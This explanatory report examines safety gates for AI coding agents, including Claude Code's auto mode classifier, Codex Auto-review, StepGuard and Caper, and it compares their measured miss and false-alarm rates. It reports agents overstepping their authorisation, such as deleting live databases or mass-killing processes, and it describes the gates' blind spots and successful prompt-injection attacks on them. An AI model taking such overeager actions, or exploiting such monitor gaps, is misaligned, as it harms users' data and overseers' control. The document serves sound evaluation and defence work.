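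As an independent test, they inspected and labelled 100 recorded runs from a data set by the chip company NVIDIA. StepGuard judged 82 correctly. It raised 12 false alarms on the 50 safe runs and missed six of the 50 unsafe ones. TS-Guard judged 56 correctly, but it was built to judge single calls and this test used finished runs.

StepGuard may also be less accurate on unfamiliar tools. Many tools in its training data resembled those in the benchmarks, so the researchers trained another version without the 186 examples whose tools were most similar. That version averaged 80.9% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 79.2% for the original. This suggests that StepGuard's accuracy doesn't depend on near-copies, but the remaining examples could still include fairly similar tools, so the test doesn't show how it would handle completely unfamiliar ones.

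Even after training on the paired data, StepGuard still flagged some harmless uses of sensitive tools. Zheng and colleagues examined all 307 of its false positives on the benchmarks and found that 43.6% were of this kind. In another 25.7%, the agent had come across something suspicious and dealt with it safely. The training had weakened the two shortcuts it was meant to remove, but they still accounted for most of the false positives.

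The 268 unsafe cases that StepGuard missed had more varied causes, including hidden malicious intent, misunderstood tools, actions that exceeded the user's permission, and sequences whose danger only became clear over several steps. Broader training data can help with some of these. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests raised accuracy on calls from AgentHarm by 8.3 points.

### Harm without an attacker

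AgentDojo, AgentDyn, ASB and AgentHarm all test agents against a malicious outsider or user, but the deletion of PocketOS's database involved neither. In such a case, the correct answer to TS-Guard's questions about harmful requests and third-party attacks would be "no", so only its general safety rating could catch the mistake.

StepGuard's training data is somewhat broader. It includes unreliable information, faulty tool results, and actions that exceed the agent's authority or lack confirmation. Some examples cover failures that originate in the agent itself. But planted instructions in material the agent reads account for 62.9% of the larger pool that the training examples came from. None of the live tests measures how often the guard stops an agent that draws the wrong conclusion from sound information. ToolEmu, which gives agents incomplete instructions, comes closer to testing this,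 but none of the three papers reports results on it.

Written rules don't depend on anyone's motives. If deleting a disk were a separate tool, a Progent policy for a routine task in the staging environment would probably not mention it, and Progent would block the call by default. However, PocketOS's agent sent its request directly to Railway's API. An agent that does this through a general command-line tool puts the whole request into one text argument, so a rule would have to recognise a deletion from the wording of the command. If the policy allowed the tool for other work without checking that wording, the deletion would go through.

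## Call gates in coding products

Coding agents do much of their work through a command line, which can run a test or delete a database. The companies that sell these agents therefore have to decide which calls can run without the user's approval. Anthropic's Claude Code originally needed the user's approval to run most commands or change a file.

### Asking a person

Users accepted 93% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them.

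If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer will still accept 99.9% of calls, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Anthropic commissioned an experiment that gives better evidence of whether users pay attention. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

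Anthropic's automatic gate, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that the gate allowed. But the testers had nothing of their own at stake, and someone protecting a company's live database might read the commands more carefully. The published results also don't compare how many safe commands the testers and the gate each stopped.

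Many users were already avoiding the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. For these users, an automatic gate replaces very little human review.

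### Which calls auto mode checks

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. By November, new versions started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page.

Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow or forbid particular calls. Auto mode suspends the broadest permissions, such as one that allows every Python command. Most read-only calls then run without a check, as do most edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic reasons that developers can review those edits with version control, and that checking them all would slow routine work.

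Nearly all other calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's calls other than simple lookups, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls.

Guards such as TS-Guard do read the results, so they may also read an attacker's planted instructions. Anthropic removed the results mainly for that reason, and removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent exceeds what its user authorised. A version given only the calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

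The missing results make some decisions harder. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't check who owns that job. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and tells the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the same material and can let the call through. This reduces false alarms, but the second stage can't catch anything the first missed.

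### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually results in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In March, a run with no user present ended at that point. Under the newer rules, the call is still blocked, but the agent keeps working. False alarms are therefore less likely to make long unattended jobs fail, but a persistently overeager agent is no longer forced to stop there.

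A user can override many blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who permits a "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared history, must also name the branch (line of development) to overwrite. The classifier also takes account of limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push", but these can be lost when the software summarises older messages. A code freeze like the one in the Replit incident would be safer as a written rule, which Claude Code enforces however long the session runs.

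### Anthropic's published error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of calls.

| Test set | Calls | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code use by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

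The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidental damage, but it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused a call or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out damage that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version it tried was worth the side effects.

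### When damaging calls are rare

Nobody has published a reliable rate of damaging calls, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose 100,000 calls reach the classifier and 100 of them are damaging. The table applies Anthropic's rates for employee traffic and real overeager actions.

| Gate | Damaging calls caught | Damaging calls let through | Safe calls stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
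|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | 7 | about 8,490 | 1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | about 400 | 17% |

About five in six blocks are false alarms, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If only ten of the 100,000 calls were damaging, the full gate would block about eight of them and about 400 safe ones, so 98% of its blocks would be false alarms.

The second stage avoids about 8,100 false alarms but lets ten additional damaging calls through. That may be a good trade on a laptop with a recent backup, where the ten calls might destroy an afternoon's work, but it would be a bad one on a server where any of them could delete a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

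### Tests with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found much higher error rates in a test designed to be difficult. The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many items they covered and how much was at risk. One of the vaguest said only that a stale job "could use attention".

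Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated test environments with auto mode on, and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

| Actions counted | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits, which auto mode exempts from checking. That exemption explains some of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check.

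Ji and colleagues' test cases were harder than Anthropic's because they put permitted and forbidden targets with similar names side by side. Anthropic's 52 actions had stood out enough for someone to refuse or flag them. The two tests also defined authorisation differently. Under Ji and colleagues' fixed rule, a job was a permitted target only if its ticket number, owner and environment all matched the request. The classifier often couldn't apply that rule because it doesn't receive the results that would show who owns a job. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's.

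A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would have moved the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The gate made little difference to how many of the 128 tasks the agent completed safely: 42 with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. The gain came from restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 out of 32. Each request ran only once in each condition, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

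### Harm that the command doesn't show

A gate that checks only the text of a command can also miss what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out and rebuilding a program. It deletes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, where a settings file defines the clearing step differently.

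Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a container with no network access and saves a snapshot beforehand. Caper then gives a language model a short report of what changed, which files the command read and whether it tried to reach the network. The changes stay if the model approves; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. GoEX also lets a call run first, but leaves the user to judge it afterwards.

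The researchers compared Caper with auto mode in Claude Code on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which carrying out an ordinary request carelessly causes harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys files. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm, then the share completed safely.

| Gate in Claude Code | SABER | YoloFS-Ext |
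|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% / 44.0% | 62.7% / 7.8% |
| Caper | 10.0% / 45.5% | 6.9% / 40.2% |

These figures reflect the design of auto mode more than the product Anthropic sells, because the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier ran on an OpenAI model. They also include tasks in which the agent never attempted anything harmful, so they aren't false-negative rates. YoloFS-Ext suits Caper especially well, because its tasks hide the harm where Caper inspects and auto mode doesn't.

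Each dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext also has a harmless version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Seeing the real effects of commands, instead of having to predict them, mainly helped the model that approves commands let safe ones through. The model prevented about as much harm either way, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it had to predict the effects and 1.0% when it saw them.

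Caper can reverse only what happens inside its container. A request to delete a database at a cloud provider would appear in the report as an attempted connection, with no evidence of what it would have destroyed.

### Attacks on the gate

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the gate, the test shows little about how much the gate added.

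Adaptive attacks may succeed more often. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) describes an outside researcher's attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, which succeeded in 10 of 15 runs across three configurations. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean an attack is impossible.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught.

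### Codex: a boundary first, then a reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands but has no general network access. Auto-review checks a call only when Codex asks to go outside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues report that, of a typical 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and 720 go to a separate reviewer agent. The reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. After four of the rejections, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

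OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had also approved, which suggests a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. That estimate assumes every request users approved was safe, which is doubtful if they often click without reading. On artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving untrusted code or leaked data. Its 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions and the 17% for Anthropic's auto mode don't show which gate is safer, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones.

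In the Trajectory Labs test, Auto-review reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The gate's effect is clearer here than in the Claude result because GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to attack without a gate. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the current version might score differently.

OpenAI's documentation warns that auto-review evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox's boundary. The protection it offers therefore depends heavily on where that boundary lies. If a developer keeps the only copy of important data inside the sandbox, the agent can destroy it without a review.

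### Evidence from real use

The closest thing to field evidence on incidents comes from Anthropic, which examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

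These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those six among 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the gate had prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved calls manually may have been doing riskier work.

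Anthropic also describes three internal incidents that auto mode prevented. In one, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have interrupted hundreds of processors training AI models. These incidents show that the gate can stop serious damage, but not how often it does or how often damage still gets through.

The number of blocks is weaker evidence. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 checked calls, all safe, would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one block.

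No independent study appears to have measured whether gates like these reduce damaging incidents in real use. A company could find out by giving the gate to a random subset of users and counting confirmed incidents in all sessions, including sessions its safety systems never flagged.
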